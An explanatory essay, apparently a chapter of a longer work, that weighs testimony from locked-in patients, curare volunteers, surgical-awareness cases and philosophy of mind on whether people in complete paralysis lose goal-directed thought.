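Jean-Dominique Bauby, who had edited the French magazine *Elle*, wrote the best-known account of LIS. A stroke in December 1995 left him able to move little except his left eyelid. An editor, Claude Mendibil, read out the alphabet, starting with the most common letters in French, and he blinked when she reached the one he wanted. He composed and memorised each passage before she arrived. *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* came out in March 1997, days before he died.

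Bauby still had goals, including some he could not act on. One evening a hospital worker switched off a football match at half-time and left before Bauby could object, which annoyed him enough that he described it in his book. But he was a professional writer with a publisher waiting for the book, so he may not have been typical.

*Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* gives the main results of a survey that Bruno and colleagues published in 2011. Of 65 people with locked-in syndrome, 72 per cent said they were happy and 82 per cent were satisfied with their personal relationships. Only 21 per cent spent most of the day on activities they considered important, and 40 per cent were dissatisfied with their social participation. If their hearts stopped, 58 per cent would not want to be resuscitated, and 7 per cent wanted euthanasia. The answers about resuscitation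 and euthanasia matter as much for the extinction hypothesis as the positive answers, because someone who does not want to be resuscitated also has a view about what should happen to them.

Bruno and colleagues invited 168 members of a French patients' association to complete a questionnaire, and 47 of them (28 per cent) called themselves happy. If everyone whose answers are missing was also happy, the figure would be 89 per cent. The missing answers are a particular problem when testing this hypothesis, because a person who had stopped pursuing goals would be among the least likely to complete the questionnaire.

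Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues surveyed 39 people in 2007 and again in 2013 for *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (2015). Nearly three-quarters reported that their quality of life had stayed the same or improved. Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues interviewed 19 people in Poland for *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life* (2019). ALS had caused their LIS, so they were closer to CLIS than most stroke survivors are. Almost all said they would choose the same life-sustaining treatment again.

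These reports are weak evidence against the extinction hypothesis, which predicts that people in LIS will keep their goals because their actions still have effects. When they blink, somebody comes. Even when they are alone, they can look away from the wall and see the window. That effect is small, but they can produce it hundreds of times a day, and a person in CLIS cannot produce it at all.

### When signalling hardly pays

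People in LIS can tell us more about what happens when their efforts bring poor results. For *What is It Like to Communicate While Locked-In?*, van Balen, van Grunsven and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven people with incomplete LIS and one who had recovered. Each interview was a written exchange that took between 23 and 79 days. The researchers also spoke to relatives and healthcare workers.

One man with ALS said that when he wants to add a remark to a group conversation, it sometimes "seems like it is not worth the effort". By the time he has typed it, the others have moved on. Operant learning should work this way, with people making fewer attempts when their attempts are rewarded less. But he added that he has to make the effort if he wants to be part of the conversation. He still wanted to take part, even though his way of doing so worked badly.

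A woman who had a stroke described the first three to five years afterwards, when none of her facial muscles worked and she could not show emotion. She cried a lot because she found it so hard not to be able to express herself. If her wish to express herself had faded as her face stopped responding, she should have become less upset about it. But she had other ways to communicate, which may have preserved the wish.

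Relatives noticed that people talked about a narrower range of things. One daughter recalled that as her mother's communication declined, "how are you" and "thank you" gave way to "cold", "warm", "drink" and "pain". Her mother was probably economising, since each word took so much effort, though an observer could take the change for the early stages of extinction, with the larger goals going first. Another woman, who has ALS, told the interviewers that by communication she means exchanging thoughts and feelings, not pointing out what she needs.

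Three of the relatives were close to someone who had later lost all communication, and they could not say what that person now wanted. The same daughter admitted that she had started to fill in her mother's wishes, as if creating "some kind of fake relationship". Her admission is a good reason not to rely on relatives' impressions of what people in CLIS want as evidence for or against the hypothesis.

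### Awake for years before anyone noticed

Some people with LIS get almost no response because nobody knows they are conscious. In a survey of 44 people with LIS in France, published in 2002, the average delay between the brain injury and the diagnosis was about two and a half months. In more than half the cases, a relative was the first to realise the person was awake. A few people wait much longer for a diagnosis, like the man doctors classed as unconscious for two decades.

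Julia Tavalaro, a young mother in New York, had a brain haemorrhage in 1966. She woke after about seven months, but hospital staff thought she was unaware and called her "the vegetable". In 1973 her family saw her try to smile at a dirty joke. A speech therapist, Arlene Kraat, then asked her to answer questions with her eyes, and she did. She later spelled with a letter board, wrote poetry and published a memoir, *Look Up for Yes*, in 1997. It describes years of anger at people who handled her and talked over her as though she were not there.

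Tavalaro's account is the strongest single piece of testimony against the slow version of the hypothesis, in which goals die out over a few years without results. She had spent about six years with almost no way of affecting what other people did. If the slow version were right, her goals should have been badly weakened, and she should have needed long training before she tried to answer anyone. But she used the first method of communicating that anyone offered her.

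Her case is not conclusive, because she could move her eyes throughout and so could choose what to look at. Her crying or grimacing must also have brought a nurse now and then, even if the nurse did not take it for a message. Animals rewarded only some of the time keep responding longer after the rewards stop than animals rewarded every time. Rare and unreliable results over six years might therefore preserve goals that would be lost if there were no results at all.

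Martin Pistorius, a South African, fell ill at 12 and lost the ability to move or speak. He began to regain awareness at about 16, but nobody was sure of it until he was 25, when an aromatherapist noticed that he was responding to her. He published a memoir, *Ghost Boy*, in 2011. In a 2015 radio interview, he described a period in which he gave up engaging with his thoughts and simply existed, much like what Birbaumer predicted.

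It did not last. Staff at his day centre sat him in front of a children's television programme he loathed, and he decided he wanted some control over his day. He taught himself to tell the time by watching sunlight move across the room. Nobody rewarded him for this or knew he was doing it. His thinking became goal-directed again while his efforts still had no effect on anyone else, which is difficult to explain if such thinking needs outward results to survive.

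Knowing the time was a kind of result, and he needed working eyes to get it. The case is therefore compatible with a hypothesis about goals that involve other people. He also remembers letting go of his thoughts as a choice, and extinction would not feel like one. But he described it years later, and people often remember a gradual change as a choice.

### Whose words are they?

Every memoir by someone who cannot speak involves a second person, whose influence varies. Bauby picked each letter, and his helpers often guessed wrongly. Once, when he was asking for his glasses (*lunettes*), somebody stopped him at *lune* and asked what he wanted with the moon. Mistakes like this suggest that the words were coming from him. Tavalaro wrote her book with the poet Richard Tayson, and Pistorius wrote his with a professional writer. Both could communicate independently by then and could correct a draft,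 so there is little reason to doubt the main events. The exact wording of thoughts from 20 years earlier is less certain, and this section does not rely on it.

This section leaves out statements made through facilitated communication, in which a helper supports the disabled person's hand or arm at a keyboard, because controlled tests have repeatedly shown that the helper chooses the letters, usually without realising it. In 2009, newspapers around the world quoted a Belgian man who had supposedly spent 23 years conscious while doctors thought he was not. His neurologist later had people show or name objects to him while his helper was out of the room, and the typed answers were wrong. Brain scans did suggest that he was conscious, but he did not write the quotations about his years of silence, which would otherwise bear directly on the hypothesis.

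### Volunteers under curare

All the testimony so far comes from people who could still move their eyes, which makes it weaker evidence about complete paralysis. Curare paralyses the eye muscles too. Paralysis with curare is also a direct test of the motor theory of thought that Birbaumer takes from Washburn.

In the 1940s, some anaesthetists believed that curare made patients unconscious as well as still, and a few used it in surgery without a sedative. Scott Smith, an American anaesthetist, asked his colleagues to paralyse him to find out. Curious Clinicians' *The Man Who Purposefully Paralyzed Himself* gives the timings from the report he and his colleagues published in 1947. They started the drug at 2:11 p.m., and by 2:20 he could not speak. At 2:26 he could still feel pain and was answering questions correctly with small movements. He lost the rest of his movement over the next 20 minutes.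 His colleagues put in a breathing tube at 2:45 and began giving an antidote at 2:51.

Smith remained conscious, and the report concluded that the drug had no effect on the brain. He certainly still had goals. Recalling the minutes before the tube went in, he said, "I would give anything to be able to take one deep breath." That he stayed conscious is also the best reason to think that Miller's paralysed rats were awake.

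In a later study, *Visual experiences during paralysis* (2011), Whitham, Fitzgibbon and colleagues completely paralysed six volunteers, who stayed awake on a ventilator. Electrodes on the head and around the eyes detected no muscle activity. The experimenters held the volunteers' eyelids open and asked them to look at a face on the left and then at one on the right, though their eyes could not move. Four of the six reported that whichever face they tried to look at became clear, as if they were looking straight at it.

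The experimenters then turned off the lights and held up a single small lamp. When the volunteers tried to look away from it, three saw it move in the direction they were trying to look. A fourth saw it move when trying to look towards where the faces had been. Three found they could steer the light, and used it to draw circles, triangles and a spiral in the dark. One tried to write a signature, but the light jerked too far for small letters.

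They noticed an effect, thought of a use for it and carried it out, though nobody had told them to draw anything. Drawing a triangle takes at least three steps in the right order. These people were thinking in a goal-directed way while unable to move at all, which rules out any theory that such thinking depends on muscles from moment to moment.

The drawings are less damaging to ideomotor theory. Whitham and colleagues explain the moving light by supposing that the brain keeps a copy of each command it sends to the eyes and uses it to work out where they are pointing. When the eyes don't move as commanded, the brain interprets the mismatch as movement of the light. The volunteers' attempts therefore had an effect they could perceive. ALS may eventually destroy the cells that issue these commands, and nobody knows whether the illusion would persist for years even in a healthy brain.

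### Effort without feedback

One piece of evidence from these experiments favours Birbaumer. Simon Gandevia and colleagues studied three fully conscious, completely paralysed people for *Respiratory sensations, cardiovascular control, kinaesthesia and transcranial stimulation during paralysis in humans* (1993). *Conscious Action/Zombie Action* quotes their descriptions of trying to move. They felt strong effort, "as if trying to move an object of immense weight". They also found it difficult to keep the effort steady for more than a few seconds, partly because they could not see or hear whether they were doing it right.

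Without feedback, the participants found it difficult within seconds to keep an effort at a constant level, which is a skill, but they went on making attempts whenever the experiment required it. Their difficulty therefore doesn't show that trying becomes rare after years without feedback. It does help to explain why people in CLIS struggle with a BCI that requires them to imagine a movement for 25 seconds without hearing anything.

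Washburn was right that muscle activity accompanies thinking in people who can move. *Thinking activates EMG in scalp electrical recordings* (2008) describes recordings from 98 people, in which mental tasks increased the electrical activity of head muscles. The same researchers recorded four other people doing mental tasks while completely paralysed, with no muscle activity. So thinking doesn't seem to require muscle activity.

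Supporters of a motor theory can still argue that thinking depends on the brain preparing movements, whether or not any muscle responds. Paralysis with curare cannot test this claim, because the drug leaves the brain's commands to the muscles intact. Evidence against the claim would have to come from people whose motor cortex has been destroyed.

### Calm volunteers and frightened ones

Whitham and colleagues' volunteers felt alert, curious and comfortable. Most of them knew the research and had asked to take part, and they had a neurologist and an anaesthetist beside them. Unlike people with ALS, who know that their paralysis is permanent, they expected to be moving again that afternoon. This difference matters for extinction because people learn little from a failed attempt if they already know why it failed and when the cause will wear off.

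*Awake Total Neuromuscular Blockade as Experienced by Anesthesiologist Volunteers* (Schuller, Voss and Barry, 2024) describes how anaesthetists experienced the paralysing drugs they give to patients. Although the ten volunteers were well informed, anxiety was common among them, according to Higher Plane of Anesthesia's *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1*, and one "honestly felt that I was going to die". Paralysis felt like a great heaviness with one of the two drugs and no different from lying comfortably at rest with the other. A tight cuff kept the drugs out of one forearm so that the volunteers could signal with that hand, which makes their reports weaker evidence about complete paralysis.

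Smith's case shows how much a person's description of an experience can depend on when they are asked. Whitham and colleagues cite the 1947 report as evidence that planned paralysis is pleasant if the person has enough air. Interviewed 30 years later, Smith remembered choking, feeling that he was drowning, and panicking so much that he felt almost psychotic. Both accounts may be true, since the choking came before he was put on the ventilator. But an interview so long afterwards is a poor guide to the order and strength of feelings that lasted a few minutes.

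People can also be wrong about an experience they have just had. To check whether the volunteers saw clearly wherever they tried to look, Whitham and colleagues held up a sentence in large print. One person could read only a few words in the middle, and another could read nothing. The clear faces the volunteers reported were probably made up partly from memory or expectation. These reports are therefore good evidence that the volunteers were thinking and trying, but weaker evidence of what their eyes were taking in.

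Without the reports, though, the recordings would have been seriously misleading. In *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures*, Halder, Juel and colleagues (2026) trained a program to tell wakefulness from deep sedation using several proposed signs of consciousness, then tested it on recordings from six volunteers who were awake and paralysed. When the program used the variety of the signal, one of the best-known measures, it classed the volunteers as unaware in every five-second stretch, but when it used the strength of the alpha rhythm, it classed 93 per cent of the stretches correctly. Most of the measures had partly been detecting muscle activity. If such a measure classes someone in CLIS as unconscious, that is therefore weak evidence that the person has stopped thinking.

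### Awake during surgery

Patients who wake during an operation have not volunteered, and often do not know what is happening to them. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* (Pandit, 2025) cites a British audit that found about one case of awareness in 8,000 anaesthetics with a paralysing drug and one in 136,000 without. Only patients who had received a paralysing drug suffered psychological trauma afterwards. They found being unable to move more distressing than pain, and some felt entombed, which suggests that they still wanted to move or call out.

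Thomas and Heinken (2025), in *Auf einmal merke ich, dass ich wach werde …*, give an unusually clear account of a paralysed patient making a plan. The patient, a 36-year-old woman training to be an anaesthetist, woke about an hour into an operation and could not tell whether it was over. She thought deliberately about how to attract attention, realised that she might still be paralysed and tried to move anyway. She could not direct any particular part of her body, but the staff saw her draw up a leg and lift her head, and she heard the surgeon say that she was awake. Unlike in CLIS, her paralysis was incomplete and her attempt succeeded within moments.

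Recall gives only a rough idea of how many patients are awake during surgery. The audit relied on patients whose reports reached a hospital's anaesthetists. Researchers who question every patient find far more cases, about one in 900 according to Halder and colleagues. Tests during surgery detect still more. Anaesthetists can put a cuff on one arm before giving the paralysing drug, then ask the patient to squeeze with that hand. Some patients do so and later remember nothing.

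In those cases the anaesthetic has probably stopped the memory from forming, so a person can understand a request, act on it and not remember it afterwards. Intensive-care patients whom doctors have paralysed to help with ventilation give similarly vague accounts. Relias Media's *Therapeutic Paralysis* describes interviews about six days after intensive care, in which most patients compared the experience to sleep and some could not tell whether they had dreamt the events they remembered. If someone who has been paralysed and drugged says they thought about nothing, they may only have forgotten what they thought.

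### Guillain–Barré syndrome

In the worst cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, even the patient's eyes and pupils stop responding, and doctors have mistaken such patients for brain-dead. The syndrome largely spares the brain, so what these patients remember after recovering should be less affected by brain disease than anything a person with late ALS could report.

Many remember having an active mind. *Altered mental status in Guillain‐Barré syndrome* cites a study in which almost a third of critically ill patients with the syndrome had mental disturbances, including emotionally charged dreams on the edge of sleep, a feeling that the body was tilting, hallucinations, and delusions, usually paranoid. These disturbances were most common about a week after the illness began and tended to last about a week. They also affected 16 per cent of the intensive-care patients in the study who did not have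 the syndrome, so noise, drugs and lost sleep probably account for many of them.

*Hallucinations in Guillain-Barré Syndrome* describes a man who was lucid apart from bodily sensations and fantasies that resembled dreams. One possible explanation mentioned in the paper is that the brain normally uses copies of its own commands to distinguish what it has produced itself from what comes from outside, and that paralysis disrupts this. The same mechanism let the volunteers under curare make a lamp appear to move in the dark.

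Vivid hallucinations show that the mind stays active during paralysis, but they are weak evidence about goals. A man who believes that the nurses are plotting against him may want to escape, or he may only be frightened. The timing of these disturbances is more useful evidence, because they tend to come early and then pass, often while the patient is still paralysed, whereas a gradual loss of purpose should appear later and persist. However, many of these patients kept some movement, most had staff who knew they were conscious, and doctors usually tell them that they can expect to recover.

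### The silence nobody has described

The people whose accounts are most relevant to the hypothesis differed in how long they went without anyone recognising a signal from them and in how much they could still move.

| Who | How long without a recognised signal | Movement left |
|---|---|---|
| Tavalaro | About six years | Eyes and a little of the face |
| Pistorius | Several years | Eyes and small movements |
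| Smith | Probably well under an hour | None by the end |
| Whitham and colleagues' volunteers | Probably an hour or so | None |
| Patients awake in surgery | Usually minutes | None or very little |
| Severe Guillain–Barré patients | Up to weeks or months | None in the worst cases |

No one in the table was both silent for years and completely unable to move. Five years of CLIS is 30 times as long as two months of Guillain–Barré paralysis and about 44,000 times as long as an hour under curare. Testimony can refute Washburn, and it makes a loss of goals within hours or days very unlikely. For a loss that takes years, the relevant witnesses are Tavalaro and Pistorius, both of whom could see and choose what to look at.

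More testimony of this kind would not show whether goal-directed thought usually survives, because only people who still want to communicate give any. Suppose 100 people spend five years in complete locked-in syndrome, 60 of them lose their goals, and surgeons then give all 100 a working speller. If only the 40 who kept their goals use it, and they write about how much they had wanted to be heard, every account will describe goals that survived, even though most people lost theirs.

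Under the hypothesis, some of the 60 might recover their goals once the speller began to bring results, and they could then describe the loss, as Pistorius did. But they would struggle to remember it accurately. People date their memories by events, such as things they were waiting for or things that went wrong, and someone who had wanted nothing for three years might have very few such events.

Researchers could get better evidence by asking people about details that can be checked than by asking whether they had gone on wanting things. K1 had been silent for about four months when he began to spell again, and the next person to regain communication may have been silent for longer. An interviewer could ask that person what they had been waiting for in a particular month, which carer they had hoped would be on duty, or what they had planned to say first, and then compare the answers with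 the family's diary and the staff rota. If the person correctly described a visit they had been counting down to two years into the silence, that would be evidence that they had a goal at a time when it could not have had any effect.

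## Whether a mind that only predicts needs to act

Some philosophers hold that a mind needs a body that can act, while others think a brain receiving sensory input is enough. Cases of paralysis are strong evidence against the idea that every thought requires a movement, but they leave open whether anyone could acquire a mind without ever moving. The extinction hypothesis depends on a different claim, that people must continue to act in order to keep their goals, which researchers have barely begun to test.

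### The Weather Watchers

In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures that are rooted to the ground and care a great deal about the weather. They watch clouds gather, form beliefs about whether it will rain, hope for sun and feel disappointed when the sky stays cloudy. They have never been able to move and have no inclination to.

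Strawson was arguing against theories that define mental states by the behaviour they lead to. According to such theories, a creature that wants sunshine must be inclined to do things that would get it some. If Weather Watchers are possible, these theories are wrong. Strawson ties desire to feeling instead. On his view, a creature wants sunshine if it would be pleased to get it.

Strawson also denies that behaviour is enough for a mind. One of his examples is a machine with a round hole and a square hole, which sorts circles from squares as they pass over it but experiences nothing. He defines a mental being as one that has experiences, or that could have them if it woke up or something stimulated it. He presents this as an intuition and does not argue for it.

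By this definition, a person in CLIS who is conscious has a mind, whatever has happened to their goals. Birbaumer would not disagree, but he and Strawson disagree about creatures that have never moved. Birbaumer denies that a person paralysed from birth could form the idea of a house, while Strawson's Weather Watchers have ideas about clouds. Each man's conclusion depends largely on how he defines a thought, so neither example is evidence against the other.

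The Weather Watchers are more useful for separating hopes from goals. They hope for sun but do not aim at it, because aiming involves some idea of how to bring it about. A person in CLIS might gradually become like them. The father who stopped trying to call his daughter over could still hope she would come, and be delighted when she did. His goal-directed thinking would have died out, as Birbaumer predicts, but he would still want things.

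### Bodies that cannot move

Theories of embodied cognition, which are about real minds rather than imaginary creatures like Strawson's, hold that the body is crucial to thinking. This seems to imply that paralysis should damage thought. Kyselo and Di Paolo (2015), in *Locked-in syndrome*, point out that people with LIS can hardly move but remain largely intact mentally. They use this fact to test three theories.

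The first is the sensorimotor approach, popularized by the philosopher Alva Noë. It holds that perceiving depends on knowing how the view would change with movement. Someone sees a plate as round, even from the side, because they know how it would look if they leaned over it. The strong reading of the theory requires a person to be able to move at the time, while the weak reading requires only that they have moved in the past. The strong reading fits badly with the volunteers under curare, who went on seeing a lamp and found a way to draw with it. The weak reading is compatible with everything known about CLIS, because everyone in the studies had been able to move for decades.

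According to the second theory, extended cognition, things outside the head can be part of a person's mind. A much-discussed example is a man with memory loss who relies on a notebook the way other people rely on memory. Some philosophers have argued that a BCI could extend a paralysed person's mind in the same way.

Kyselo and Di Paolo prefer the third theory, enactivism. Enactivists regard a living body as a system that keeps itself going, and thinking as the way such a system makes sense of what matters to it. Kyselo and Di Paolo argue that being embodied depends on forms of agency that survive paralysis, not on movement. A woman in CLIS who finds the room too hot is still making sense of her surroundings in terms of her own needs.

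If agency does not require movement, thought in a paralysed person does not easily refute enactivism. But losing movement is then no reason by itself to expect a loss of goals, which weakens any support the theory could give to the extinction hypothesis. Enactivists also need to specify which forms of agency they mean. If the term covers whatever a paralysed person turns out to retain, no patient could count against the theory.

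The philosopher Sven Walter complained in 2010 that people writing about LIS and BCIs were confusing the claim that the body influences thinking with the claim that bodily processes are part of thinking. He said they also confused using the surroundings to save mental effort with having a mind that extends into them. Walter argued that a BCI does not extend a person's mind, because it restores a way of acting, which is a bodily ability. He thought enactivism was more relevant to paralysed patients but difficult to test, because a normal score on an ordinary test of memory or attention counts against it only if the test measures what enactivists mean by thinking.

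The distinction between influence and dependence matters for Birbaumer's own use of these ideas. In 2012 he and Giulia Liberati extended the extinction hypothesis to people in a minimally conscious state, who have severely altered consciousness but show small, repeatable signs of awareness. They assumed that movement influences thinking, and suggested on that basis that patients who hardly move, and whose efforts have few consequences, may lose their goal-directed thinking. They proposed countering the loss with BCIs that respond when a patient imagines moving or finding their way around.

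The conclusion is much stronger than the assumption, because one thing can influence another without being necessary for it. Music influences people's moods, but people who live in silence still have moods. The proposed treatment might exercise a weakened ability to think toward a goal, but it is hard to see how it could restart that ability once it has gone, since a patient can use such a BCI only by imagining something on purpose, which is already goal-directed thinking.

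Philosophers have also argued about whether paralysis changes who a person is. In *Locked-in Syndrome and BCI*, Kyselo (2011) rejects extended cognition as an account of how a BCI affects the self, and suggests treating the self as a form of human autonomy. On that view, K1's speller would have mattered to his self because it let him decide again what he ate and who came back in the evening, whether or not the electrodes became part of his mind. Dan Zahavi, in *Locked-in syndrome*, doubts that the condition overturns older accounts of the person, which stress consciousness, self-consciousness and autonomy. Neither argument depends on what happens to a person's goals after years without communication.

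### Two ways to reduce an error

Predictive processing gives a more exact account of what paralysis takes away. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the difference between the prediction and what arrives. In *The self-evidencing brain*, Hohwy compares it to a scientist whose results do not fit a hypothesis, and who can either revise the hypothesis or go back to the laboratory and change what they measure. Likewise, the brain can revise its beliefs, which is perception, or change its input through action, which theorists call active inference.

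The quantity that the brain is supposed to reduce is called free energy:

free energy = complexity − accuracy

Complexity measures how far a person's beliefs have moved from what they believed before. Accuracy measures how well the new beliefs explain the input. Let s stand for the possible causes of a sound and o for the sound itself. If p(s) is the probability a person gave each cause beforehand and q(s) the probability they give it now, then:

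complexity = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(s)]

accuracy = Σ q(s) ln p(o | s)

Suppose a man in CLIS hears someone come in. At this hour it is a nurse 80 per cent of the time and his daughter the other 20 per cent. The steps are light, as his daughter's are 80 per cent of the time and the nurse's 20 per cent.

| What he believes after hearing the steps | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
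| Still 80 per cent likely to be the nurse | 0 | −1.33 | 1.33 |
| Equally likely to be either | 0.22 | −0.92 | 1.14 |
| Certainly his daughter | 1.61 | −0.22 | 1.83 |

If he ignores the footsteps, his beliefs explain them badly. Concluding at once that they are his daughter's would explain them well but depart much too far from what he knew before. The best belief is between these two and follows from probability theory, and he can reach it without moving.

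But no belief about this sound can bring his free energy below 1.14, which reflects how unlikely light steps were before he heard them. To lower it next time, he could learn which days his daughter visits, or he could act to change what he hears and feels. In LIS he might have expected to feel her hand in his, called her over with his eyes, and felt it. In CLIS he can no longer act in this way, but he can still revise his beliefs about a sound and learn when she visits.

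*Hierarchical inference and the recapitulating, self-evidencing, slowing brain* lists five ways of reducing free energy: perception, belief updating, action, attention and simplifying the model. Complete paralysis removes only action. The man can still choose his input by listening for his daughter's voice over the noise of the ventilator, though this changes nothing in the room. The woman who answered by attending to a flickering lamp showed that attention can survive the loss of all movement.

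### Hohwy's secluded brain

Hohwy concludes that the mind is much more cut off from the world than embodied theories suggest. His argument starts with a footprint in the snow outside a window. A burglar is the best explanation for the footprint, and the footprint is then evidence that there was a burglar. If a neighbour suggests that a hoaxer made it, pointing at the footprint again won't help, and some other evidence is needed. Hohwy argues that the brain is in this position with respect to everything at once, because it cannot check what causes its sensory input independently of that input and has to infer whatever lies beyond the senses.

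Hohwy counts the body among the hidden causes of sensation, with the muscles and the heart in principle as hidden as a distant galaxy. On his account, the mind begins where the senses deliver their signals and ends where the brain passes on its predictions about movement, mostly in the spinal cord. He thinks a system without a body could still perceive and simplify its model.

CLIS looks like a good case for this kind of internalism. Curare and Guillain–Barré syndrome interrupt the path to the muscles beyond the spinal cord, so on Hohwy's account they leave the mind intact. ALS is a less clear case because it kills both the cells that run from the spinal cord to the muscles and cells that run from the motor cortex to the spinal cord, and Hohwy's account places those cortical cells inside the mind's boundary. If a person with late ALS lost their goals, Hohwy could attribute the loss to damage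 inside that boundary.

Cosmelli and Thompson, enactivists whom Hohwy discusses, object to the idea of a mind sealed in a skull. They argue that keeping an isolated brain alive and working would take something very like a body in an environment. Hohwy grants that the brain may need all this, but he thinks it supports the mind without being part of it. For a person in CLIS, the ventilator, the feeding tube and the carers who turn them over at night provide this support. Whether it counts as part of the mind doesn't change what anyone should expect a patient to do with a BCI.

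One can accept predictive processing without accepting Hohwy's conclusion. Andy Clark, another defender of the theory, argues in *Busting out* that a predictive brain can still be part of a larger thinking system that includes the body and its tools. K1 and his speller could be described either way. He heard a tone, changed the firing of his brain cells, and heard the tone change. Clark could treat the whole circuit as doing the thinking, while Hohwy could treat the tone as one more cause for K1's brain to model.

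The theory has also given action a larger role since Hohwy wrote that paper. In the opening chapter of his later book, *The self-evidencing agent*, Hohwy describes active inference as more central than the older account of perception. He still thinks the mind is alone with its evidence, which he calls "epistemic solitude", but he combines this with "inescapable causal embedding" in the world. If planning and choosing are now the core of the theory, a person who cannot act has lost more than the 2010s version suggested.

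### Why anyone moves at all

According to active inference, when someone decides to lift a hand, their brain predicts the feeling of a raised hand, and reflexes in the spinal cord move the arm until the feeling matches. But at first the hand is still lying on the table, so the signals from the arm contradict the prediction. The brain could remove this error much more easily by dropping the prediction, but if brains did that, nobody would ever move.

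Hohwy answers that staying still keeps prediction errors low only for a short time. The world changes, so an unmoving person's information goes out of date and their errors grow. To start a movement, the brain gives less weight to signals about the body's current state, so that the prediction of movement can override them. He sees evidence for this in people's difficulty tickling themselves, since the brain plays down sensations during its own movements.

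The first half of this answer may not hold in CLIS. An animal that stays still gets hungry, cold and lost, but other people act for a patient in CLIS, including by feeding them. Food is rewarding partly because it corrects a shortage, and Kübler and Birbaumer suggested in 2008 that rewards become less rewarding when machines keep the body's state constant, as might happen to a rat on a ventilator. But machines leave many problems uncorrected, including the dry eyes and the bedsore that K1 complained about.

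### A predictive route to extinction

Hohwy does not apply his account to CLIS. What follows is a reconstruction of how active inference could lead to something like extinction.

When a man with complete locked-in syndrome tries to lift his hand, his brain predicts the feeling of a raised hand and gives less weight to the signals that contradict it. The hand doesn't move, and the signals continue to indicate that it is on the sheet. His brain can then reduce the error only by giving up the prediction, which in this theory means giving up the intention.

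After thousands of failures, he may learn the more general lesson that he controls nothing. Hohwy uses "policy" to mean a course of action together with the sensations it should bring. Someone can walk to a museum through the park and see trees, or along the main road and see cars, and they choose by ranking these policies. If the same sensations always follow whether the man calls for his daughter or does nothing, he has no basis for ranking one above the other, and he stops trying because it takes effort.

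So far this resembles ordinary extinction, in which giving up on a method need not mean giving up on the goal. Active inference links the two more closely. Hohwy writes that to intend to go to the museum is to predict the sensory input of being there. If a goal is a kind of prediction, repeated disappointment might wear away the goal as well as the effort. This gives Birbaumer a better argument than ideomotor theory does for the claim he needed, that wanting fades along with trying.

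A weakness of this account is that some wants persist however often they go unmet. Starving people do not come to expect hunger and stop minding it. Active inference deals with this by supposing that organisms have some expectations, such as being warm and fed, that define the kind of creature they are and do not change when they go unmet. These wants should survive any length of paralysis, while learned and optional goals, like going to a barbecue, would be more at risk.

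Unlike ordinary extinction, this predicts that in CLIS, wishes about the body should outlast wishes about other people and plans. The little available evidence does not support that prediction. The woman with the lamp wanted to give her father a present, and one of the first things K1 did with the speller was thank the people who had built it. But neither patient had gone years without any result, and K1 also complained about his bedsore in the same few days.

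### How quickly control could come back

The reconstruction also implies that recovery could be quick, because a person who has learned that nothing responds to them has a belief, and good evidence can change a belief quickly. Suppose a woman who has been in CLIS for years thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a new device will work for her. A working device responds to 90 per cent of attempts, and a broken one seems to respond, by coincidence, to 1 per cent. After one apparent response, she should put the chance that it works at about 48 per cent, and after two in a row at about 99 per cent. If she had started at one in a million, four in a row would take her past 98 per cent.

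Under the simple rule for extinction, recovery took 21 successes. The woman in this example needs two, because she checks whether something has changed instead of averaging over her whole history. Animals that quickly relearn an extinguished response seem to do something similar.

A brain can also lower free energy by simplifying its model, a slower process that could do more lasting damage in CLIS. In the formula, extra detail raises complexity, so it is worth keeping only if it makes the input easier to explain. When nothing a person does has an effect, detailed knowledge of how to get things done explains almost nothing. A brain that works as the theory describes might discard that knowledge over several years. The woman would then have to rebuild an ability, which would take more than a handful of responses.

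Researchers could tell these two processes apart by how long people take to recover. K1 shifted the pitch of the tone on his first attempt and matched a target 12 days later. It seems more likely that he changed his mind about whether anything works than that he rebuilt a lost ability. But he had been without results for only about four months, which may be too short for much simplification.

A patient can still succeed at private efforts such as recalling a name, so the conclusion that they control nothing is too strong. Active inference also covers the body's internal regulation. The brain still adjusts heart rate and sweating, for example, and can sense the effects. It is unknown whether this control helps preserve deliberate goals. It may do very little, because most of it is unintentional.

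Cole (2007) concludes in *The phenomenology of agency and intention in the face of paralysis* that a sense of agency can return for some people despite paralysis. The paper discusses people who had lost movement or sensation through spinal injury, stroke or nerve disease. People with such conditions can usually still control other parts of their bodies, so the return of their sense of agency may depend on successful actions that are impossible in CLIS.

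One part of the theory might be testable in CLIS without any reply from the patient. If trying to move requires the brain to give less weight to signals from the body, then the brain's response to a touch on the hand should shrink while the patient is trying to move that hand. Researchers could stroke the hand with a brush, as they did with the woman in Utrecht, and compare periods when they ask the patient to try with periods when they ask for rest. A smaller response during the trying periods would suggest the patient was still forming intentions. If the response did not differ, the result would be hard to interpret, since the patient might be asleep, or the effect might depend on the movement itself and not on the attempt.

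### Acquiring a mind, keeping it and using it

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one. The first is that a creature has to act to acquire a mind, the second is that it has to go on acting to keep one, and the third is that it has to act, or at least be able to act, whenever it has a thought.

People in CLIS and the volunteers under curare can't test the claim about acquiring a mind, because they had all moved freely for years before they were paralysed. Even Martin Pistorius, who lost his movement at 12, had spent his earlier childhood acting on the world. A person completely paralysed since before birth would be a test, but any method of communicating with that person to find out what they thought would assume they had already learned a great deal. The claim matters more for systems that have never had a body, such as language models.

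The claim that a mind must be able to act in order to have a thought at that moment is the easiest to test. Volunteers paralysed with curare have already refuted its simplest form, because they could still think. The claim can be true only if the brain's preparation of movement counts as acting. A completely paralysed person whose motor cortex had been destroyed could settle whether thought needs that preparation, but would have to communicate through a brain-computer interface that read some other part of the brain.

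The extinction hypothesis is a version of the claim that keeping a mind requires action, but Birbaumer thinks the risk is to goal-directed thought, which is narrower than a mind. A conscious person with no goals left would still have a mind by Strawson's definition, and probably by most people's. The patients' cases can test the narrower claim that people lose their goals unless their efforts occasionally get results. K1's case tested this for only a few months, and the case of the woman with the lamp did not test it because she practiced regularly.

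If thinking required movement at the same time, hospitals would have no reason to offer a brain-computer interface (BCI) to people with complete locked-in syndrome. If goals only fade when pursuing them brings no results, a BCI is the treatment, and under the predictive account the first few sessions probably matter most.

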